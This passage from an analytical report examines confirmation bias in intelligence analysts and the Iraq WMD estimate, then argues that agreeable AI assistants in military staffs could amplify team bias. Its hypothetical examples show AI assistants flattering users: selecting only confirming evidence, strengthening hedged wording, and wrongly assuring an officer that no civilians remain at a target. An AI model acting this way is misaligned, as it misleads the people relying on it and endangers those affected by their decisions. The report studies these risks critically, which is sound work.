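
| Participants | Grid while reading | Ratings at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
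| Former or current intelligence analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| No analysis experience | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Of the participants' 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers considered relevant, only 14 went in the opposite direction from the researchers' own ratings. As with the Army analysts, the bias was in how strongly people rated evidence whose direction they had understood.

Among people with analysis experience, the correlation between earlier confidence and ratings was about half as strong as among those without it. Earlier confidence explained about 5% of the variation in the experienced group's ratings, compared with 22% in the other group's. Experienced people also differed more from one another, so experience had not led them to see the evidence the same way. The grid seemed to help only people without experience.

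These comparisons involve very few people. The most striking figure, 0.77, comes from five participants. The statistical tests also treated each person's nine correlations as separate observations, which makes the results look firmer than they are.

Some of the correlation may reflect knowledge rather than bias. An engineer who knows how easily static electricity ignites powder might think static the likely cause from the start and, for the same reason, rate later evidence for it highly. The researchers could have separated bias from knowledge by randomly varying which explanation people came to favour first.

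### Dutch analysts who weighed both sides

In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) argue that analysts don't deserve their reputation for confirmation bias. In their second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used 12 pieces of evidence to compare two hypotheses, labelled only A and B. A grid showed whether each piece was highly consistent, consistent, inconsistent or highly inconsistent with each hypothesis. The table gives the totals for the first task, counting each "highly" rating twice.

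| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | 9 | 6 |
| Evidence against | 10 | 4 |
| Balance | −1 | +2 |

Someone who counts only supporting evidence will choose A, while someone who counts only contrary evidence or weighs both kinds will choose B. A second task separated the two strategies that lead to B. By this method, 66.1% of the participants weighed both kinds, 19.4% relied only on supporting evidence and 14.5% relied only on contrary evidence.

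Most of them also considered the quality of the evidence. In another pair of tasks, they first chose a hypothesis and then learned how credible each piece of evidence was. The evidence for the initially stronger hypothesis turned out to have low or medium credibility, and 83.3% of those who had chosen it switched.

Non-analysts did much worse on the first task. In the first study, 55 staff and students at a British university did it in the same layout, and 61.8% chose A, compared with 19.4% of the Dutch group. This doesn't show that military work or training explains the gap, because the British group was also younger and mostly female, and it scored far lower on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

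The Dutch result is good evidence that most analysts don't ignore contrary evidence, but it is compatible with the bias in the two earlier experiments. The Dutch participants had no opinion about A or B, and the researchers had already decided what each piece of evidence meant and how strong it was. The Army analysts and the participants in the Iowa experiment had to judge the meaning and strength of the evidence themselves, and their bias appeared in those judgments. An officer who adds up a list of signs fairly may still have marked the fuel as strong evidence of an attack, and the two earlier exercises as weak evidence against one, when making the list. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks did not test how analysts search for or interpret new evidence.

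### National risk analysts before and after training

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested people who assess dangers such as floods, pandemics and war for a European government. Their work is related to intelligence analysis, but many were scientists or other specialists who did risk analysis only part-time. Of the 71 who attended the session, 56 gave usable answers, more than half of all such analysts in the country. The comparison group was 116 master's students in risk-related programmes.

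The questions measured whether people chose tests that would confirm a hypothesis over tests that could refute it. Some came from Wason's research on hypothesis testing. Scores ran from 0, for no biased answers, to 1. Analysts and students both showed bias in every condition, but analysts showed less. The lowest average was about 0.35 for analysts and 0.45 for students.

The analysts did better on both questions about national risks and unrelated questions, although the researchers had expected a difference only on the questions about national risks. The difference on unrelated questions remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and previous knowledge of cognitive biases. Analysing risks may have made the analysts less biased, but governments may also choose people who already reason well.

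The score measures a habit that, as Klayman and Ha showed, helps on some questions and misleads on others, so a score of 0.35 doesn't mean that analysts get 35% of their assessments wrong.

Everyone then received about 40 minutes of training, which included a lecture on biases and a group exercise about a racing team, modelled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups scored lower on a second questionnaire, by similar amounts. Half the participants had received the two questionnaires in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the improvement. But no group answered both questionnaires without training, so practice could explain part of it. The analysts also answered the second questionnaire right after the training, and nobody tested them again weeks later.

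Both analysts and students rated themselves as less biased than the average person. These ratings had no detectable relationship to their actual scores, so asking analysts whether they are biased would be a poor way to identify those who are.

Together, the experiments suggest that analysts have a moderate confirmation bias, probably smaller than that of novices, and that it mainly affects how much weight they give to contrary evidence. None of them measured how often this bias produces a wrong assessment in real work, but the Iraq inquiries can show how it might have contributed to one.

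### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a type of report meant to be their most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. In it, they stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004). The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Nobody had found any such weapons by July 2004, when PBS (2004) covered the first major inquiry.

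That inquiry was the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and read about 45,000 pages of documents. They tried to ignore postwar findings until they had finished with the earlier material. This was sensible because, as the committee notes, a conclusion can turn out right or wrong whether or not the analysis was careful. A commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb published a second inquiry, *Report to the President of the United States*, in March 2005.

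Both inquiries concluded that the agencies had started from the assumption that Iraq had the weapons. This was reasonable at first, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors had discovered a nuclear programme more advanced than the agencies had believed. But the committee's vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said the agencies never questioned the assumption and read almost every ambiguous piece of information as support for it (*Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence*, 2004).

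Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes are the best-known example. The tubes were seen as evidence of a nuclear programme mainly by people who already believed Iraq had one. The CIA judged that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more suitable for ordinary artillery rockets, and the Silberman–Robb commission later concluded they were for rockets.

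Analysts gave less weight to evidence that didn't fit their view. The Los Angeles Times article *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported that the CIA had discarded information that contradicted its view of Iraq. The commission described the same problem as a shift in the burden of proof, in which analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons.

Even a lack of evidence could support the assumption that Iraq had weapons. The agencies wrote in the estimate that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest. This was possible, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But unless the concealment is perfect, failing to find weapons is still some evidence that they don't exist. Suppose the chance that a country has weapons is 50%, and a search would find them 40% of the time if they existed. A search that finds nothing should lower the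 chance to about 38%. Analysts who attribute the empty search to concealment and stay at 50% have ignored this evidence.

### How one judgment supported the next

The committee also criticized what it called layering, in which analysts built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, satellite images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical weapons. The analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical munitions, and this inference helped support the judgment that Iraq had resumed production. The agencies estimated a chemical weapons stockpile of 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year, while admitting that they had little specific information about it.

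A hypothetical example shows how layering inflates confidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the trucks are there for chemical weapons. If they are, there is an 80% chance that Iraq is moving such weapons, and if it is, an 80% chance that it has resumed production. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. An analyst who treats each judgment as settled before making the next will report an 80% chance that Iraq has resumed production.

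The assumption also influenced which evidence the agencies collected. The commission pointed out that they had taken more satellite images of the suspected sites, which was one reason they saw more trucks. Analysts interpreted the extra sightings as a sign of greater activity. They could have avoided this mistake by dividing the number of sightings by the number of images.

Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence about mobile laboratories. American analysts had not interviewed him before the war, and his story turned out to be false. Some intelligence officers had doubted him, but their doubts did not reach the policymakers who relied on his claims.

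Political pressure is a rival explanation for the whole failure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) notes that the October 2002 estimate differed from earlier assessments in a way that suggests undue influence on the agencies but does not prove it. Neither official inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their judgments, though the commission added that the climate had not encouraged anyone to doubt the accepted view. An analyst who knows what the government expects may conform without being told to and may not be aware of doing so, which makes interviews a poor way to detect this influence.

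### Janis's theory and the committee's use of it

The Senate committee called the shared presumption a "group think" dynamic. It affected collectors and managers as well as analysts, according to the text of the committee's conclusions on OnTheIssues. PBS summarized a related finding that the agencies had not encouraged analysts to challenge their assumptions or consider alternative arguments.

Janis (1972) had introduced the theory in *Victims of Groupthink*, a study of American foreign policy decisions such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The theory has three parts:

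- **Conditions:** The members of a group value belonging to it. The danger grows if the group is isolated, if its leader promotes a favourite option, if it has no orderly method for making decisions, or if it is under stress.
- **Symptoms:** Members feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings and hold a crude view of their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who objects and take silence for agreement. Some protect the group from unwelcome information.
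- **Results:** The group considers few alternatives, searches poorly for information, overlooks the risks of its choice and makes no plans in case it fails.

The committee's evidence fits the third part best, because the agencies considered few alternatives and treated evidence selectively. But a group can do both for reasons unrelated to its members' wish to stay on good terms. To show that Janis's process was at work, the committee would also have needed evidence of the first two parts, such as analysts who kept quiet about their doubts for the sake of the group.

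### Jervis's objections

In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis objected to the diagnosis of groupthink. Janis's theory is about small groups whose members meet face to face and care about one another's approval. The people who worked on Iraq were spread across many agencies, some of them rivals. They disagreed openly, and the estimate included the Energy Department's view of the tubes and the State Department's doubts about the nuclear programme. Foreign intelligence services, which were outside any such group, also believed that Iraq had weapons.

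Jervis also thought that the inquiries had been too quick to treat the influence of prior beliefs as an error. Everyone has to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what they already know. When a country buys chemicals that could be used for either weapons or pesticides, suspicion is more reasonable if that country has made chemical weapons before. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

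Jervis also objects that the inquiries examined one failure and found biased reasoning, but did not check whether analysts had reasoned the same way when they were right. If the analysts had, the reasoning alone can't explain the failure.

These objections are stronger against the word "groupthink" than against the charge of biased reasoning. Analysts could reasonably use Iraq's history to interpret the tubes, but they could not then reasonably count the tubes as full additional evidence of a weapons programme, because that interpretation already depended partly on the belief that the tubes were supposed to support. Jervis accepted that the agencies had been far too confident, and such double counting may have contributed.

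### Experiments on groupthink

Experiments support some parts of Janis's theory better than others. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Flowers had small teams of students discuss a problem under leaders trained either to announce their preferred solution early or to encourage discussion first. Teams whose leaders encouraged discussion first proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the team members already knew one another made no clear difference, although Janis had considered cohesion essential.

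Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues found more support for the theory in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). Groups made poorer decisions when the researchers had both strengthened members' sense of belonging and put the group's reputation at risk. Cohesion may therefore do harm mainly when the group's image is also threatened.

*Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making* (Mullen, Anthony and colleagues, 1994) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups tended to make worse decisions when their cohesion was based on members liking one another, and better ones when it was based on commitment to the task.

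The evidence from historical cases is similar. In *Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (1992), Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues had raters score descriptions of real government decisions. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion and outside threats did not.

Most of the experiments used students who met once and had no careers to protect, so the results may understate the pressure to agree in a real headquarters. Even so, there is stronger evidence that discussion suffers because a leader states a view early than because the team is friendly.

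### Individual bias, shared assumptions and suppressed dissent

The Iraq failure is hard to describe in one word because an assessment team can go wrong in at least three ways, and each can happen without the others. Suppose five analysts all wrongly conclude that the autumn exercise is cover for an attack.

The first possibility is individual bias, where each analyst has given too little weight to the two earlier exercises, as the Army analysts did with contrary reports. If the analysts favour different theories, their biases can partly cancel out when they compare their conclusions.

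They may instead share an assumption, for example that this army never buys so much fuel without a reason. Each analyst can then reason carefully and still reach the same wrong answer. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five analysts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If all five answers depend on the same assumption, the majority will be right only 70% of the time.

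In a case of suppressed dissent, one of the five knows that the assumption is doubtful but says nothing, or speaks up and is ignored. The information that could correct the mistake is already in the team. Janis's theory is mainly about this failure. The dispute over the tubes doesn't fit it well, because the dissenters put their view in writing and the majority was not persuaded. The doubts about Curveball fit better because they never reached the people who needed them, though poor communication may explain this as well as pressure to conform does.

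Information can get lost in a military staff even when nobody suppresses it. In one exercise that Fallesen describes, battalion staffs remembered only 63% of the important information that colleagues had passed to them. In another, the commander of an army corps and other officers were free to question assumptions and sometimes did, but typically nobody tried to find out whether the assumptions were true, so they stayed in place.

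The failures therefore call for different remedies. Training like the risk analysts received may help a person weigh evidence more fairly, but it won't reveal an assumption that everyone on the team considers a fact. Inviting objections helps if someone has doubts, but otherwise the team needs information or people from outside.

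## How agreeable AI could add to bias in staffs and assessment teams

Even without AI, teams of analysts can share a wrong assumption or fail to consider a colleague's doubts. Agreeable AI could make these failures more common in at least five ways. Each is an inference that combines results from individuals, mostly civilians, with research on groups.

### What staffs now use

The most detailed public figures come from the United States, where two systems are in wide use. In December 2025, the War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its personnel access to commercial language models. An official quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day. A day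 later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has used the portal.

The War Department has certified GenAI.mil, which offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, only for unclassified information, so an analyst could not use it for an assessment based on secret reports. But analysts will soon have AI for classified work too, because the War Department has agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, where it is supposed to combine data and support decisions. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) also describes officials who use GenAI.mil to draft documents for Congress.

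The other system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An official said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Marine Corps widened access to the system in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

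These figures cover users and targets, but not how often analysts tell an assistant what they suspect or how readily it agrees. A user's opinion probably has little chance to affect some of Maven's work, such as merging streams of data. The routes to bias below apply mainly to tools that staff question in ordinary language.

### Evidence chosen for the first hypothesis

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) describes how AI lets commanders and staffs spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it. If the AI assembles the information badly, careful interpretation may not make up for that.

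Suppose the officer from the earlier examples works with four colleagues on an assessment of the autumn exercise. The officer suspects an attack and asks an assistant what in the files supports that view. The assistant again lists the three warning signs and leaves out the two earlier exercises.

In the number game, the closest experimental parallel, people who received examples from an ordinary assistant became more confident but seldom found the rule. Experiments on single users can't show a further problem that arises in teams. When analysts make different mistakes, comparing notes can expose some of them. But if all five analysts put the same suspicion to the same assistant, they may all receive the same three signs and miss the same two exercises, and comparing notes would then not reveal what they missed.

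Unlike the players of that game, analysts have other sources, and one analyst may remember last year's exercise. Nobody has published a test of whether an assistant with access to a classified archive selects different documents when the user states a different view. A team could run this test by asking once for signs of an attack and once for signs of an ordinary exercise, then comparing the documents the assistant selects. It could also ask without stating its hypothesis.

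Hiding the hypothesis won't help if the assistant and the team learned the same assumption from the same history. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian Navy commander, argues in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* that this happens in military planning. The paper describes planners who assume, for example, that an adversary's past behaviour predicts its intentions, and systems whose training data reflect the same beliefs. The system can still generate an unusual scenario, but it assigns a low confidence score, and the scenario ends up in an annex that the commander never reads.

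This would produce agreement without sycophancy, because it can happen even when the system has no information about its user's views. It also calls for a different safeguard. Srivatsan suggests that a designated officer with authority to bypass the normal chain of command should certify that the commander has considered the annex.

### Firmer wording in the draft

Suppose an officer writes that a military exercise "is likely" to be cover for an attack and asks an AI assistant to make the paragraph clearer. The assistant changes the phrase to "is very likely". If the officer's service uses "likely" for chances of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%, a 60% judgment is now presented as 80% to 95% without any new evidence. The commander sees only the final wording. Another team may then use that judgment as a premise, which is how uncertainty disappeared from parts of the 2002 US intelligence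 estimate on Iraq.

In the economic tasks, people who used the more sycophantic AI made much the same choices as people without AI but were surer that their side was right. An author who is similarly sure might accept the firmer wording without noticing the change. But none of the experiments described so far gave an AI a hedged judgment to edit and then checked whether it kept the hedges, so the drafting route is the most speculative of the five. A model could also add so many caveats that a well-supported 90% estimate reads like a guess.

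Terrill (2026) explains in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* that Marine units have had to report their operations through a Maven tool called ODIN since July 2026. Marines enter structured data instead of writing situation reports, and AI combines the entries into a dashboard for commanders. With no written report, an assistant can't make its wording more confident, but a form preserves doubt only if it has a field for it. Without one, "six trucks, possibly carrying fuel" could become "six fuel trucks".

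For written assessments, the analyst can record a probability before any editing and have a colleague compare it with the final text. An AI could help with this, and Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) proposes a tool that rejects vague phrases and requires a number. The analyst should choose that number without the AI's help, because a number suggested by the AI would itself be advice.

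### Reassurance before the meeting

The night before the team meets, the officer goes over the argument with the assistant, which calls it sound. The officer arrives feeling that the question is settled and hardly listens when a logistics specialist on the team says the extra fuel may be ordinary winter stock.

The best evidence that agreeable AI could make staff less open to their colleagues' views is that people who had discussed a personal problem with an agreeable AI felt more strongly than users of a neutral AI that they had talked it through enough. The researchers did not test whether these people then listened less or changed their minds less often in a group. A military meeting also differs from discussing a private problem with an AI, because colleagues will raise objections whether or not the officer feels a need to hear them.

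The effect on the team would depend on who received the reassurance. If all five analysts lean towards an attack, they may arrive more confident in that view and dismiss the point about the fuel. If they lean in different directions, reassurance could make them argue harder, which may be unpleasant but is the opposite of groupthink. If the logistics specialist had also consulted the assistant, it might have called the winter-stock theory sensible and made the specialist more willing to mention it.

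The team can reduce the risk by having each analyst write down an estimate, then discussing the estimates before anyone consults the assistant. The leader should also speak late, because student teams in an earlier experiment used fewer of the available facts when their leader stated a preference first.

Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit*, an essay by a Royal Navy medical officer, suggests why reassurance from AI may matter more when the recipient is a commander. Staff officers who sense which plan a commander prefers may already emphasize the evidence for it, even unintentionally. If an AI assistant did the same, the commander would lose one of the few sources that might have disagreed. The essay concludes that a commander whose first instinct has AI support needs a team that is readier than usual to challenge it. The argument is based on experience of military culture, and the essay doesn't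 report any test of it.

### The assistant as a sixth opinion

At the briefing, the officer tells the commander that five analysts and the AI system all expect an attack. If the AI system read the analysts' drafts before answering, its agreement adds no evidence, but the commander may not know this.

Several results suggest that people could make this mistake. In the political experiments, people viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Pathologists appeared to rely more on an AI's prediction when it made the same error they had. During an American staff exercise, a planner defended a flawed plan by saying that the machine had approved it. But no study has tested how much weight commanders give to an assistant's agreement, or whether they give it less when they learn that the assistant had seen the team's view. Some commanders may give it very little. Israeli military personnel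 were less willing to approve a strike based on information from an AI than on information from human intelligence officers.

AI may also make it harder to tell how many people formed their opinions independently. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says that when people write with language models, the text loses signals about its author that readers need to evaluate it. Five assessments written with the help of one assistant might use the same phrases and present their arguments in the same order. A commander would then find it hard to tell whether five people had reasoned separately or worked from one draft.

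A short note beside each judgment could prevent this by listing the original sources and whether the assistant had been given the team's view before it answered. Srivatsan recommends that staffs go further and run separate AI systems that start from different assumptions. Agreement between them would be more informative than agreement between systems trained on the same assumptions, which Srivatsan calls an "echo". Buying from two companies would not guarantee different assumptions, because their models may have been trained on much of the same text.

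### How five cautious reports can become near-certainty

If five analysts each believe there is a 60% chance of an attack, or odds of 1.5 to 1, a commander who starts at even odds and treats their reports as independent will multiply the odds by 1.5 for each report. After five reports, the commander's odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%.

Suppose that agreement from an AI raises each analyst's confidence from 60% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, without adding evidence. Five such reports imply odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability above 99.9%.

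| How the commander treats the reports | Each analyst at 60% | Each analyst at 80% after AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five rest on one source | 60% | 80% |
| Five independent reports | 88% | more than 99.9% |

If all five analysts rely on the same satellite image of the field hospitals and read it the same way, the team has only one piece of evidence, and the justified figure is still 60%. Even if each analyst had independent evidence, the justified figure would be 88%, because the AI added no evidence.

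The two mistakes distort the commander's estimate much more together than separately. With double counting alone, the commander puts the chance of no attack at 12%, and with inflated confidence alone, at 20%. With both, the estimate falls below one in a thousand, because the commander multiplies by the inflated odds five times.

The 20-point lift is large compared with the effect of sycophantic chatbots on certainty about political issues, which was about 4 points. If agreement raised each analyst's probability by that amount, from 60% to 64%, combining five reports as if they were independent would give 95% instead of 88%. An individual analyst probably wouldn't notice the change, but it would more than halve the commander's remaining doubt. However, most of the error in this version comes from counting one source five times, which teams can do without AI.

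Few commanders multiply odds in their heads. One who averaged the five reports would get 60% or 64% and avoid the worst of the problem, but an average would be too cautious if the reports were independent. Listing the sources behind each report therefore helps whichever method the commander uses.

### Which tool the team keeps

After the exercise, the headquarters asks its analysts which assistant they would like to use next year. If they choose the one that agreed with them most, the other four routes to bias become more likely next time.

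In one experiment, civilians chose an agreeable AI more often than a neutral or challenging one. In the economic tasks, however, people were no more eager to return to a more sycophantic AI. Analysts might therefore avoid an assistant that challenges them but not seek out the most agreeable one.

It is also unclear how much users' preferences affect which AI tools they use in a military organization. GenAI.mil offers several models, so users have some choice. Analysts have less say over Maven. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary directed officials to make Maven a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year. Marine units must use ODIN.

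Popularity can also influence decisions because officials present it as a sign of success. One told the conference that everybody wants Maven once they see its power. Rapid adoption is good evidence that people find a tool useful, perhaps because it saves time, but not that their assessments have become more accurate. A headquarters could test accuracy by asking each candidate tool about past exercises with known outcomes, with half the questions phrased by someone who expects an attack and half by someone who doesn't. It could then use users' ratings to choose between tools that did equally well.

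### How AI could improve a team's judgment

The same features that could spread a mistake could also spread a correction. In the economic tasks, the ordinary AI moderated people's choices, probably by raising points they had overlooked. If the assistant tells all five analysts about the two earlier exercises, and this halves the odds they give an attack from 1.5 to 0.75, each analyst's estimate falls from 60% to 43%. Such a correction would be especially valuable to a team whose members share a wrong assumption, since they can't get the missing fact from one another.

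The German soldiers gave better answers with an AI tool without becoming more confident. This is some military evidence for such a benefit, but not evidence that the tool corrected views they already held.

Advice that moderates strong views can also make a team less well informed. This happens if the logistics specialist knows exactly how much fuel this army stores for winter, is 90% sure that no attack is coming, and drops to 75% because of the advice. Moderation helps when the person with the strong view has overlooked a fact, but it hurts when the view rests on knowledge that no one else on the team has.

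Private access to an AI could also help analysts raise doubts they would otherwise suppress. A junior analyst who disagrees with the majority may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish in front of senior colleagues. With an assistant, the analyst can try out the objection, ask for the strongest reply and find out which evidence would settle the question. Even sycophancy could be useful here, because an assistant that supports whoever is using it will support a dissenter too. It would also encourage some bad objections, but a team can usually reject each one in a few minutes, while a good objection that nobody hears may leave the whole assessment wrong.

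A doubt that an analyst discusses with an AI helps the commander only if the analyst also brings it to the meeting. An analyst who feels the matter has already been properly discussed may be less inclined to do so. No study has measured whether private conversations with an AI make junior staff speak up more or less.

A more direct approach is to build an assistant designed to disagree. Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, two retired lieutenant colonels who work at the US Army's staff college, propose one in Small Wars Journal. Their "Chief Skeptic" would make users list rival explanations and judge every piece of evidence against each one. They believe it would have dismantled the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction by making policymakers consider whether Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

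They have not tested the idea, and the claim about Iraq is too strong if Jervis was right that better analysis would only have made the agencies less certain. A similar grid seemed to help only novices in the USS Iowa experiment, and in the number game, examples chosen to disprove people's hypotheses helped less than random ones. An assistant that shows the evidence for every explanation therefore looks more promising than one that always opposes the user.

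Srivatsan proposes a "Dissent Mode" in which the AI must argue against the commander's preferred plan. Srivatsan also wants commanders to state in advance which observations would prove the plan's assumptions wrong. For instance, the officer's team could agree to lower its estimate if the reservists go home by a certain date. Agreeing on this beforehand doesn't require AI, and it makes the departure harder to reinterpret as a deception.

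Small changes to a model's instructions may partly reduce its tendency to agree with users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* reports that telling a model to "be cautious" or to "consider de-escalation" significantly reduced its tendency to recommend escalation in national security scenarios. That study concerned escalation, not agreement, but Naveed and Fain similarly found that instructions to be objective made an assistant keep more of its correct answers. But if a few words of caution can change a recommendation, a commander's remark about wanting to act quickly might change it too.

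### Who has warned of these risks, and on what evidence

*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), by the international law researcher Kwik, is about sycophancy in military AI. Kwik expects it to worsen users' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organizations trust AI too much in the long term. In a hypothetical example from Asser Institute's *[New publication] “Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary of the paper, an AI assistant tells an officer that no civilians remain at a target, although a family has just taken shelter there. Research on civilian models supports the premise that AI tends to agree with its users, but Kwik's two predictions about armed forces are theoretical.

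Kwik recommends both changing the models and training their users, arguing that developers can't remove sycophancy completely. The experiments described earlier provided more support for teaching people to phrase their questions better than for warning them about sycophancy, though some of the mistakes of people taught this way still got into the AI's advice.

The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, raised the same concern in a commentary on 9 June 2026, calling AI sycophancy a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reported in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. According to the commentary, agreeable AI could reinforce users' prejudices, distort assessments to fit choices already made and leave out alternatives, making miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. The newspaper also claimed that the dangers far exceed those in daily life.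 It is plausible that the stakes are higher, but Liu's report mentions no incident, experiment or figure to show how often the problem occurs. The commentary is therefore better evidence that the Chinese military takes the risk seriously than of the risk itself.

In a report on military decision advantage, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a broader warning that applies even when AI is not sycophantic. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, a badly trained or misapplied AI feeds wrong information into a crisis and leads to unintended escalation. The report advises commanders to use AI for narrow questions and to leave the interpretation of an adversary's intentions to people. The officer could follow this advice by using the assistant only to look up past exercises, which would also give it fewer opinions to agree with. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* adds that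 users need to understand how a system's output may affect their confirmation bias and automation bias, especially under stress.

Srivatsan goes further than the others and presents the 2026 war with Iran as proof. According to Srivatsan, AI tools that matched commanders' preferences treated attacks on the Gulf's economic infrastructure as unlikely, and planners were unprepared when Iran carried them out. Srivatsan does not quote the tools' output or compare it with what human planners expected, so planners could have been just as surprised without AI. Srivatsan also cites a strike on a primary school in Minab, attributing it to satellite images taken before the building became a school. If so, the cause was old data, and a less agreeable assistant could have made the same mistake.

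The people Defense One quotes worry mostly about what AI does to its users' thinking. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, says officers must remain able to criticize what an AI shows them. Dehghani, who helped write a paper arguing that language models make their users think more alike, adds that the models may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that reveal rare exceptions. The claim that users think more alike rests on published research, but the claim about analysts is a prediction, and the article doesn't describe anyone testing it. Defense One also cites Wharton researchers who found that people followed an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. This is automation bias, which doesn't require the AI to agree with the user.

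The article's most concrete evidence is about missing checks. A former senior military official who had worked on AI for combat said that safeguards to keep users sharp may not be in place because the armed forces adopted the models so quickly. An official at Anthropic, whose models military planners were using, said the company had not validated that its model could reliably compile lists of targets. The company also could not tell how the armed forces were using its tools, and learned only afterwards that they had used them to help plan a raid into Venezuela.
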